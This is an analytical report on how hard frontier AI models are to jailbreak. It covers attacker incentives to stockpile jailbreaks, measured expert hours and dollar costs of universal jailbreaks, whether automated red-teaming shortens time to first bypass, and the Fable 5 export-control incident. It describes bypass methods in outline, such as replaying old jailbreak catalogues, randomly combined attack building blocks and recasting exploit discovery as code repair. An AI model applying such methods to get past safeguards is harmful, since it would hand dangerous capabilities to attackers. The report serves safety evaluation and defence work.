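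### Jailbreaks that nobody publishes

Safeguards can look weaker than they are when many people test them, but they can also look stronger than they are when attackers keep jailbreaks secret. An attacker who uses a good jailbreak risks losing it, since the provider may notice and block it. In July 2026, dlscience argued in the essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* that some attackers may therefore be saving their best methods for more capable models, with which they could do more.

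The essay presents a simple model of this choice. The attacker can use a jailbreak now or wait Δ months. The chance that it still works halves every h months, because the provider may improve its classifiers, someone else may report the same method, or the method may fail on newer models. Meanwhile the models become more useful to the attacker. Each time their capability doubles, which takes τ months, the value of a working jailbreak rises by as much as it is worth today. If using it now is worth 1, the expected value of waiting is

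U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The first factor shrinks with time and the second grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = h / ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative.

The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, roughly the recent doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete, according to the research group METR. With that value, an attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of three months does best to use it almost at once. The best delay is about four months for a half-life of six months, and 13 months for a half-life of a year.

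The incentive to wait is weaker than these delays suggest. With a half-life of six months, waiting raises the expected value by only 22%, so even a slightly impatient attacker would not wait. With a half-life of a year, waiting raises it by 90%, but there is still a 53% chance that the jailbreak will have stopped working by then.

The formula also leaves out the possibility of using a jailbreak now and again later. Suppose the first use has a chance q of going unnoticed, which would leave the jailbreak as good as if it had never been used. Using it now is then better than waiting if q is above about 18% for a half-life of six months, or about 47% for a half-life of a year. Attackers therefore have reason to save a jailbreak mainly when the provider is good at detecting attacks. Good monitoring might then have the side effect of keeping the best jailbreaks out of the public record.

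dlscience compares this behaviour to the stockpiling of software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. The essay cites an estimate by Ablon and Bogart that half of such flaws survive for about five years before someone discovers and discloses them. Jailbreaks probably don't last as long. A flaw in a program stays there until someone changes that part of the code, whereas a jailbreak has to survive new training and new classifiers each time the developer replaces the model. On the other hand, developers don't always fix what they know about, and the essay notes that some new models are vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. An attacker who expects that has even more reason to believe a secret method will last.

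The essay also mentions skilled people who have not yet tried to jailbreak anything, because current models can't help them enough. They might already have the expertise to build strong attacks and would start once it became worthwhile. Attempts in a model's first week don't measure what this group could do, however many hobbyists and security companies take part.

The essay documents no case of a stockpile, and its writer considers it only "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups have one. Evidence either way would be hard to find. If attackers are saving methods for more capable models, strong new attacks should appear after a large jump in capability, such as Fable 5 or Astra. The public claims about those two models don't show this, but someone who had kept a method secret for a year probably wouldn't announce that they had started using it.

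## How much effort does a serious bypass take?

The time to first bypass depends on how many people try and on what they count as a bypass. A more useful measure of a model's safeguards is how much work skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak for the most serious requests, such as those for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. That work doesn't shrink when a launch attracts more hackers. Testers have measured it in hours of expert time, computing time and dollars, and these measures can give very different impressions of the same model.

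### Minutes and hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried, though some took much longer than others. They compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness in the earlier model, which then complied with 98% of requests about biological misuse. The expert needed more than seven hours to jailbreak the later model and had to develop a new, more complex attack, which succeeded 89% of the time.

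This fortyfold increase comes from comparing just two models. The institute doesn't name them or say whether the same company made both. Recent models from different companies can differ by more than a factor of ten, so part of the increase may reflect who made the two models rather than progress over time.

The table shows how long experts needed to develop a universal jailbreak in this comparison and three others.

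| Comparison | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | Over ten times as long |
| One model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

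Safeguards are stronger for some kinds of request than for others, which helps explain why a model can look robust in its developer's tests while people post its toxic replies on Twitter the day it is released. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in a narrow set of requests, mainly about biological misuse. Those requests may also be easier to block without annoying legitimate users, because fewer of them ask about such things. But coverage was uneven even within a single category of misuse, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

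The institute also checked whether more capable models have stronger safeguards. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. This fits, but doesn't prove, the institute's view that robustness depends mostly on how much a company invests in its defences.

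### What an expert's hours leave out

The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than an expert's seven hours to develop a similar attack, which could mean weeks. Its testers also often have help that criminals lack. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It switched off some safeguards and account enforcement so the testers could study one part of the system at a time. An outsider would have to infer most of this from refusals, and might lose their account in the process.

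On the other hand, only the first person to find a jailbreak has to do this work. The earlier of the institute's two models took only 10 minutes to bypass because its weakness was already public. Seven hours is only one working day, and a group prepared to spend months on a weapon could spend many such days on a jailbreak if it had the skills or could hire someone who did.

The success rates measure whether the models complied. The institute cautions that they don't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it, but it reports that the answers its universal jailbreaks extracted were generally about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

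### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model in April 2026, the institute found a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its separate tests with outside red teamers. That is weaker evidence than a new attack would have provided, because a fix can stop a known jailbreak without stopping a variation on it.

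For GPT-5.6, released in July, the institute and OpenAI worked in rounds in which the institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. OpenAI acknowledges that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, apparently without making it less capable. By launch, OpenAI had worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

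These testers again had unusual access. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and they saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Four private organisations had similar access during more than a month of testing, and OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch.

The institute needed over seven hours to jailbreak one model in 2025 and six hours for another in 2026, but these times don't show that safeguards stopped improving. The 2025 figure is for biological misuse and the 2026 figure is for hacking, which is harder to police because defenders and attackers ask for much of the same help. In the institute's 2025 comparison, a jailbreak for requests outside biology took only 10 minutes. Six hours for cyber misuse may therefore be a considerable improvement, although the two tests involved different requests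 and possibly different standards of success.

### A search costing 700,000 GPU-hours

OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, combining several techniques, including reinforcement learning and optimisation. The search used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years.

OpenAI focuses on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would have to work much harder and would get worse results. OpenAI therefore tested the jailbreaks on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, where a single task may take hundreds of tool calls. The success rate was the share of tasks the attacker could get the model to solve while evading all the safeguards throughout.

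| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Best jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Best jailbreak, with the original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Best jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak itself barely reduced the model's ability. The drop from 83.0% to 10.0% came from blocking, so an attacker who got past the safeguards would have had nearly the full model. Long tasks help the defender because they give the safeguards many chances to intervene. If each task took 200 steps, a single block ended the task and blocks occurred independently, the safeguards would only have to block about 1% of the steps to produce such a drop, since 0.99^200 is about 0.13.

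The final 0% applies to this one jailbreak after OpenAI had studied it and adjusted the safeguards, so it doesn't measure how often a new one would succeed. The institute's results also suggest that the size of the search is a poor guide to the strength of the safeguards, because a team of people kept finding universal jailbreaks that OpenAI had not yet blocked. A company can search with enormous computing power and still miss attacks that experts find in an afternoon. OpenAI gives no CyberGym success rates for the institute's jailbreaks, so we can't say whether people or machines did better.

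### A price for each model

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 measures the effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues made 1,000 jailbreaks by combining building blocks at random, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500 combinations. An automated toolkit then tested them all on four models in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, it first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per field and dropped those that failed on more than half. To count as universal, the remaining jailbreaks had to pass a second test on 24 requests and then succeed on at least 75% of a full set of 72.

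The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 the red teamer chose, 385 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither method found any universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

FAR.AI's headline figures are $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each is the total cost of the random search on that model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that FAR.AI spent only about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak counts towards these figures if it is universal in at least one field. Most of those from the random search worked in only one, and none was universal in biology for any model. The technical report therefore doesn't support the claim in the announcement, *Introducing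 the AI Security Leaderboard*, that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field.

An average of this kind can also make an attack look too cheap, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and many of those found may be near-copies of one another. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tests jailbreaks one at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and, if it does well enough, continues to 103. The expected cost is

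c × (8 + 95s) × (V / W) × R,

where c is the price of one query, s is the average chance that a candidate passes the short test, V is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R corrects for near-copies and is 1 if there are none.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a query costs 10 cents, R is 1.5, and out of 1,000 candidates, 100 pass the short test and 20 pass both tests. Each candidate then takes 17.5 queries on average and costs $1.75. The attacker has to test 75 candidates, which costs about $131.

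| Estimated cost of one universal jailbreak | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

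The estimated cost depends heavily on the method. FAR.AI's announcement gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber field, apparently using the simple average, while the second method gives $206. If the attacker skips the short test, the median cost across the five fields rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5, and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any particular price.

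### Why $14,200 is a floor

The $14,200 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound on the cost of a bypass, used where the search found none. If 1,000 randomly chosen candidates all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work. Someone drawing at random from the same pool would then have to test more than 330 on average to find one that works, and the bound is the estimated cost of doing so. Twice as many failures would roughly double it. The bound is the same wherever the search found nothing, so it isn't evidence that Fable 5 is better defended than Grok 4.5 against biological misuse.

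Other attackers could spend less. The red teamer's choices were universal about 12 times as often as random ones against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both methods mostly exploited the same weaknesses, since each model did worst in nearly the same fields under both. FAR.AI also deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so the leaderboard leaves out the attacker loops of PAIR, TAP and GPT-Red. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute published an automated attack that succeeded against leading companies' classifiers, though it set off many flags.

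The true cost would be higher for some attackers, because the estimates cover only the price of queries and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took experts time to build.

The biological results need particular caution because FAR.AI's automated judge missed a third of the real successes in biology when checked against human labels. If that error rate applied to every reply, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% on average and usually fall short of the 75% threshold. The judge therefore probably explains some of the missing biological jailbreaks. It can't explain all of the difference, because it recognised ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 among those the red teamer had chosen. It recognised none for Grok 4.5, so xAI may have strengthened the model's biological safeguards between the two versions. In cyber, the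 judge missed only 11% of successes, which makes the absence of universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more convincing there.

A clean result on this test guarantees little. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 jailbreaks was universal for GPT-5.5, but the institute developed a universal one in six hours. Even at $1,000 an hour, that work would have cost $6,000. The two results don't contradict each other, because the institute had privileged access and may have attacked an earlier version of the safeguards. FAR.AI tested common, ready-made attacks, while the institute's experts designed one for GPT-5.5.

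### The newest models

FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models appear, but the July prices seem to be the latest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, and the evidence on those models is less direct.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that none of the older cyber jailbreaks OpenAI tried produced a qualifying exploit on its benchmark. Automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added safeguards against them. OpenAI reports using 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of this effort, but that figure counts only the target model's computing power, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also says its newer attackers achieve more with the same computing power.

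The four private organisations that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. This is a better result than GPT-5.6's, but the card's account of jailbreak testing doesn't mention the AI Security Institute, which had bypassed GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round. Without a similar test, it is hard to tell how many hours it would take to bypass Astra's safeguards.

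Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which OpenAI ran on the models without their surrounding safeguards. Astra refused 98.2% of the most severe biological requests, compared with 10.3% for Sol, and 91.5% of the cyber requests, compared with 59.0%. These figures exaggerate the improvement, because attacker models had written the jailbreaks to break earlier GPT models. Still, half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra had probably learned more than how to recognise its own training examples.

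For Claude, the best evidence is still about Fable 5, which withstood FAR.AI's toolkit and thousands of hours of pre-launch testing. No comparable figures in hours or dollars seem to exist for Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduces an index that partly tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Such a test can compare models, but it doesn't measure how long a determined expert would need to bypass the safeguards.

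Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the rate was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success after about 12 attempts on Neon and 50 on Astra. But safeguards are much harder to break for some requests than for others, so these attempt counts are only a rough guide. A single success would also be far less than a universal jailbreak.

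## Has automation shortened the time to first bypass?

Automation clearly speeds up some of the work of breaking a new model, but no study has shown that bypasses appear sooner because of it. For any one tester, the time from release to public report is roughly

access + min(reuse, discovery) + checking + publishing.

The tester has to get access to the model, then find a jailbreak by reusing a known method or discovering a new one, whichever is quicker. They then have to check that it works and decide when to publish.

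Speeding up the search for a jailbreak can't save more time than the search takes. AIM Intelligence took half an hour to jailbreak Claude Opus 4.6 but announced it five days after the model's release, so an instant jailbreak would have shortened those five days by only about 0.4%.

The most exact timings come from Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 at about 10:00 am on December 11, 2025. Promptfoo, which makes software for automated red teaming, started adding support for the model at 10:24, then ran a test that produced its first "critical finding" at 10:29. About 24 of the 29 minutes passed before the search began. In May 2024, Pliny posted a jailbreak for GPT-4o at 2:29 pm, about four hours after OpenAI launched the model at around 10:30 am, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*.

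Pliny's four hours end with a public post, while Promptfoo's 29 minutes end with an entry in its own test results, so the shorter time doesn't show that automation sped up the first bypass. Promptfoo's findings also seem to have been fairly mild, since GPT-5.2 did worst on impersonation, graphic and sexual content, and harassment. The 10:29 finding may not have been a jailbreak, because 4.3% of Promptfoo's harmful requests succeeded without one. With its jailbreak strategies, the rate rose to 61.0% for single messages and 78.5% for longer conversations.

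### Replaying old jailbreaks

Automation most obviously speeds up reuse, because a program can send a stored collection of jailbreaks to a new model as soon as it is available. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks they report, does this with its whole catalogue at every launch. It says 11 of its existing jailbreaks worked on Claude Fable 5 within hours of release, before anyone there had done any new research. This claim comes from a vendor that sells a scanner for this kind of test, and its post gives neither the size of the catalogue nor the standard for success. Anthropic's testers had found no universal jailbreak before the launch, so the 11 may all have been narrow.

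Even if the count is right, it doesn't show that the replay had to be automatic. 0DIN counted 91 of its jailbreaks that had worked on the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose the 11 that worked on Fable 5 were all among those 91. One picked at random would then have had a 12% chance of working on Fable 5. The chance that at least one worked would have been 48% with five picks and about 95% with 20. A person can paste 20 prompts into a chat window in an hour or so. Having the collection, which human researchers had contributed to, would have saved that person far more time than having a program to replay it.

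In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused every harmful request that the testers put to it directly. They then tried a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on 100% of requests, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. This took about 15 minutes of a person's time. DeepSeek had apparently done nothing effective about the jailbreak, although it was already public. Across all three attacks in *Security Stress Test*, success rates ranged from 98% to 100% in every field, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

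Some old jailbreaks should work on a new model even if the developer trains it from scratch. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied how many do in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 small models, from three separate pre-training runs on each of 25 collections of text. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, and tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

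In 67% of model pairs that shared a pre-training run, the same jailbreak template, out of 91, was the most effective on both models. This fell to 27% when the two models came from separate runs on the same text. But on the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model, a model from a separate run complied only about 7% less often, or 8% if its training text was also different. An attacker's best jailbreak for one model may therefore not be the best for another, but a collection of strong ones should still include several that work.

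These models had only a billion parameters each, and Chang and colleagues counted any coherent answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. More importantly, a commercial developer can train its next model on the jailbreaks that worked on the last one, which makes them harder to reuse. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-ran 11 published attack methods on eight GPT models and four Llama models. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within the same family. 0DIN's counts also fell across successive Claude models, though it had less time to test Fable 5.

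Automation can also help to build the collection. According to *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), engineers often take weeks or months to add a newly published attack to a testing toolkit. The paper's system uses one AI agent to plan the program from a paper describing an attack, another to write it and a third to check it. It reproduced 30 attacks, eight of them from the text of a paper alone, in an average of 28.2 minutes each. The success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with no clear tendency to be higher or lower. This saves a lot of time, but mostly before a model's release, because testers can prepare the collection in advance. It would shorten the time to first bypass mainly when somebody publishes a relevant method shortly before or after the release.

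### Finding a new one

An attacker takes longer when no old jailbreak works and they have to find a new one. FAR.AI's testers spent 15 minutes on the public jailbreak of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about 45 and 150 minutes on their other two attacks. The difference was much larger for Davies's team at the AI Security Institute, which needed 10 minutes when a public attack worked and over seven hours when it had to develop a new one. Blocking known jailbreaks can therefore delay attackers by more time than they could save by replaying those jailbreaks faster.

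It is unclear whether attacker models discover new methods faster than people do, because most studies report success rates instead of times. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), a system succeeded 78% of the time using only attacks proposed by its own agent, and 75% using only human-made attacks. It did best with both, at 82% or 86% (the paper gives both figures). Evidently, attacker models could already contribute useful methods in early 2025.

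People still find some attacks that automated searches miss. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites evidence that the best attacker models do as well as experienced human red teamers. But it also points out that some strategies people discovered do not arise naturally in automated searches, and that these work on many models once found. People, in turn, often miss strange-looking inputs that an algorithm finds. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), native speakers of Afrikaans got harmful replies 89% of the time, compared with 69% for an automated system. The difference in Kiswahili was not significant, but only one person took part.

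*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a timed comparison. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles, many of which involved getting a model to reveal a hidden string. People who used automation for at least part of a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked only by hand. But successful attempts by hand were quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes with automation.

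Neither difference is strong evidence about cause. People who can write attack software may be better at solving these puzzles anyway, which would inflate the success rate for automation. Mulla and colleagues warn that the times are also biased, because people don't write programs for puzzles they can solve in two minutes. Their method of sorting the attempts adds to this bias. They could not see directly who was using automation, so they began by labelling sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated. A very quick success would therefore usually count as manual, even if the person had used automation. The study also ran from February 2024 to March 2025 on a puzzle platform, so it doesn't measure how quickly people break a newly released model.

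### Checking and publishing

Automated judges can score hundreds of replies in the time a person takes to read one, but their false positives also appear sooner. At 100 replies a minute, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will report its first success after about a minute on average, even if nobody can jailbreak the model. Automation might therefore bring forward the first claimed jailbreak much more than the first real one.

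A careful tester has to read the flagged replies before publishing. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an AI agent that lets one operator run hundreds of attacks in an afternoon. The scarce skill is then deciding which of several hundred findings matter. For dangerous content, this may require a chemist or biologist, whose work automation doesn't replace.

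Automation has little effect on when people publish. 0DIN had its results for Fable 5 on June 9 but posted them on June 16, a week after the release. Pliny's claim had been public for days by then, so 0DIN's fast replay did not shorten the time to first bypass. A fast replay might shorten it for another release if 0DIN published at once.

### How much time was left to save?

The strongest reason to doubt that automation has shortened the time to first bypass is that people were already quick without much of it. Automation could have saved at most four hours on Pliny's GPT-4o jailbreak, and some of that time must have gone on tasks such as writing the post. According to VentureBeat, he had been jailbreaking models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft since 2023. He also reused methods, and Gülen notes that his approach to OpenAI's open-weight models in August 2025 was basically the one he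 had used on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. One experienced person with a good set of prompts can apparently do much of what a replay program does.

Pliny may now be using automation. SecurityWeek reported that he said he had broken Fable 5 with "multi-agent" prompting methods, which presumably means that several AI agents worked on the attack. If so, automation contributed to the first public claim of a Fable 5 jailbreak. But the claim came within 48 hours of the model's release, no faster than his earlier claims, and Anthropic disputes that he jailbroke the model.

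The public record shows no clear shortening of the time to first bypass between 2024 and 2026. This doesn't settle whether automation made attackers faster, because safeguards improved over the same period. Developers now search for jailbreaks before release, often with the same kinds of tools attackers use. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI built GPT-Red to find weaknesses before deployment. An outsider with a similar tool would therefore find many of the easy jailbreaks already blocked. Experts now need hours instead of minutes to break the best-defended models. Automation could have sped up attackers while better safeguards slowed them down, leaving the time to first bypass about the same. Without automation, it might have grown from hours to weeks.

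If the times had become shorter, automation would be only one possible reason. More people now try to break each new model, which shortens the wait for the first success even if each tester works no faster than before. 0DIN says its community alone includes tens of thousands of researchers. Automation may be partly responsible for the larger number of testers, because it lets people with less skill take part.

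Automated attacks can also succeed through random search. FAR.AI's toolkit combined known building blocks at random and found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the building blocks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. An attacker that learns from refusals should have the greatest advantage on models that resist random search, but none of the first public claims includes evidence that such an attacker was used.

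### A comparison that would settle it

The evidence supports only the claim that automated replay can find, within hours, any stored jailbreak that the developer has failed to block. This plausibly brings forward the first bypass of some models by a few hours, especially those whose developers do little testing of their own. Attacker models plausibly also speed up the discovery of new jailbreaks for well-defended models, where there is more time to save. But nobody seems to have compared how long people and automated attackers take to bypass the same newly released model.

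A good experiment would separate the value of a collection from the value of automation. Researchers could randomly assign testers of similar skill to four groups:

- working by hand, with no stored jailbreaks;
- working by hand, with a collection;
- using software that replays the same collection;
- using an attacker model that has the collection and can also search for new jailbreaks.

Comparing replay of the collection by hand and by software would show what automation adds to reuse, and comparing the replay software with the attacker model would show what intelligent search adds. Every group would need the same access to the target model and the same standard for a serious bypass, with experts checking the answers. Researchers should measure the time to the first confirmed bypass instead of to publication, and include testers who never succeed in the results.

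*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes two problems with such comparisons. Open competitions attract many beginners and people who submit the same attack repeatedly, so the average entrant's results understate human attackers' ability. Attempts also vary widely in time and expense. An automated attacker may make orders of magnitude more of them and still finish sooner. Recruiting experienced testers would reduce the first problem, and comparing hours and dollars instead of attempts would reduce the second.

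Because luck plays such a large part, the experiment would need many testers. If testers have a constant chance of success per hour, researchers would need about 33 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that automation halves the average time. The four groups would then require 132 people to test one model, and the result might differ for another model. A developer could run the experiment shortly before a launch, when outside testers already have access and nobody has yet published a jailbreak that they could copy.

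## What happened when a reported bypass took a model off the market?

In June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to the model because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users. Nothing in the public record shows that the jailbreak came from an automated search. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who believed she was the only outsider to have read the jailbreak report, describes a manual process in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The case still shows what an early bypass can lead to, however it is found.

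### Three days on the market

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon tested both versions and an Opus model on open-source code with publicly known flaws, and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. According to Anthropic, in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

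Amazon CEO Andy Jassy discussed the finding in a call with the White House. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that he alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. Kahn found it unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5 or when it first told Anthropic about the problem.

The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign person, including its own employees, access. Under US rules, letting a foreign national use a controlled technology counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it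 switched both models off for everyone.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, called this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It advised companies to look for internal tools and automated workflows that might be calling the models unnoticed.

On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the model.

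### The government's concern

In the letter imposing the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson of Reuters, who saw a copy. The administration also said that the report of a jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

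Officials objected to both the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it. CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The administration blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

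The worry behind this was reasonable. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. An official who learned that a simple change of request had got past one of those safeguards could wonder what a hostile intelligence service would get past with months of work.

Members of Congress criticized how the government acted. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), House members asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law sets out for controlling emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reports. Senator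 Mark Warner questioned whether the motive was national security, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic, according to CyberScoop. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. These objections don't establish how serious the jailbreak was, since even a hasty or hostile decision can be a response to a real danger.

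### How serious was it?

Anthropic argued first that the method was narrow. It unlocked little beyond the repair of flawed code, and thousands of hours of testing before the release had found no universal jailbreak. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It warned that if every company had to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak, the release of new frontier models would essentially halt. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

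Its second argument was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it lists could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

This comparison is probably the best evidence in the dispute, because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that only matches what an unprotected model will do. But it covers only the flaws that Amazon used, which were already public or planted for the test. If the same request also worked on a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find, the jailbreak would be much more serious. Anthropic's account of the incident doesn't describe any test of this.

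Moussouris went further than Anthropic by denying that any bypass had occurred. She founded Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In her view, the requests worked because they were defensive. Defenders need a model to repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write tests to confirm it worked. She predicted that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence, and noted that attackers would still have foreign and open-weight models.

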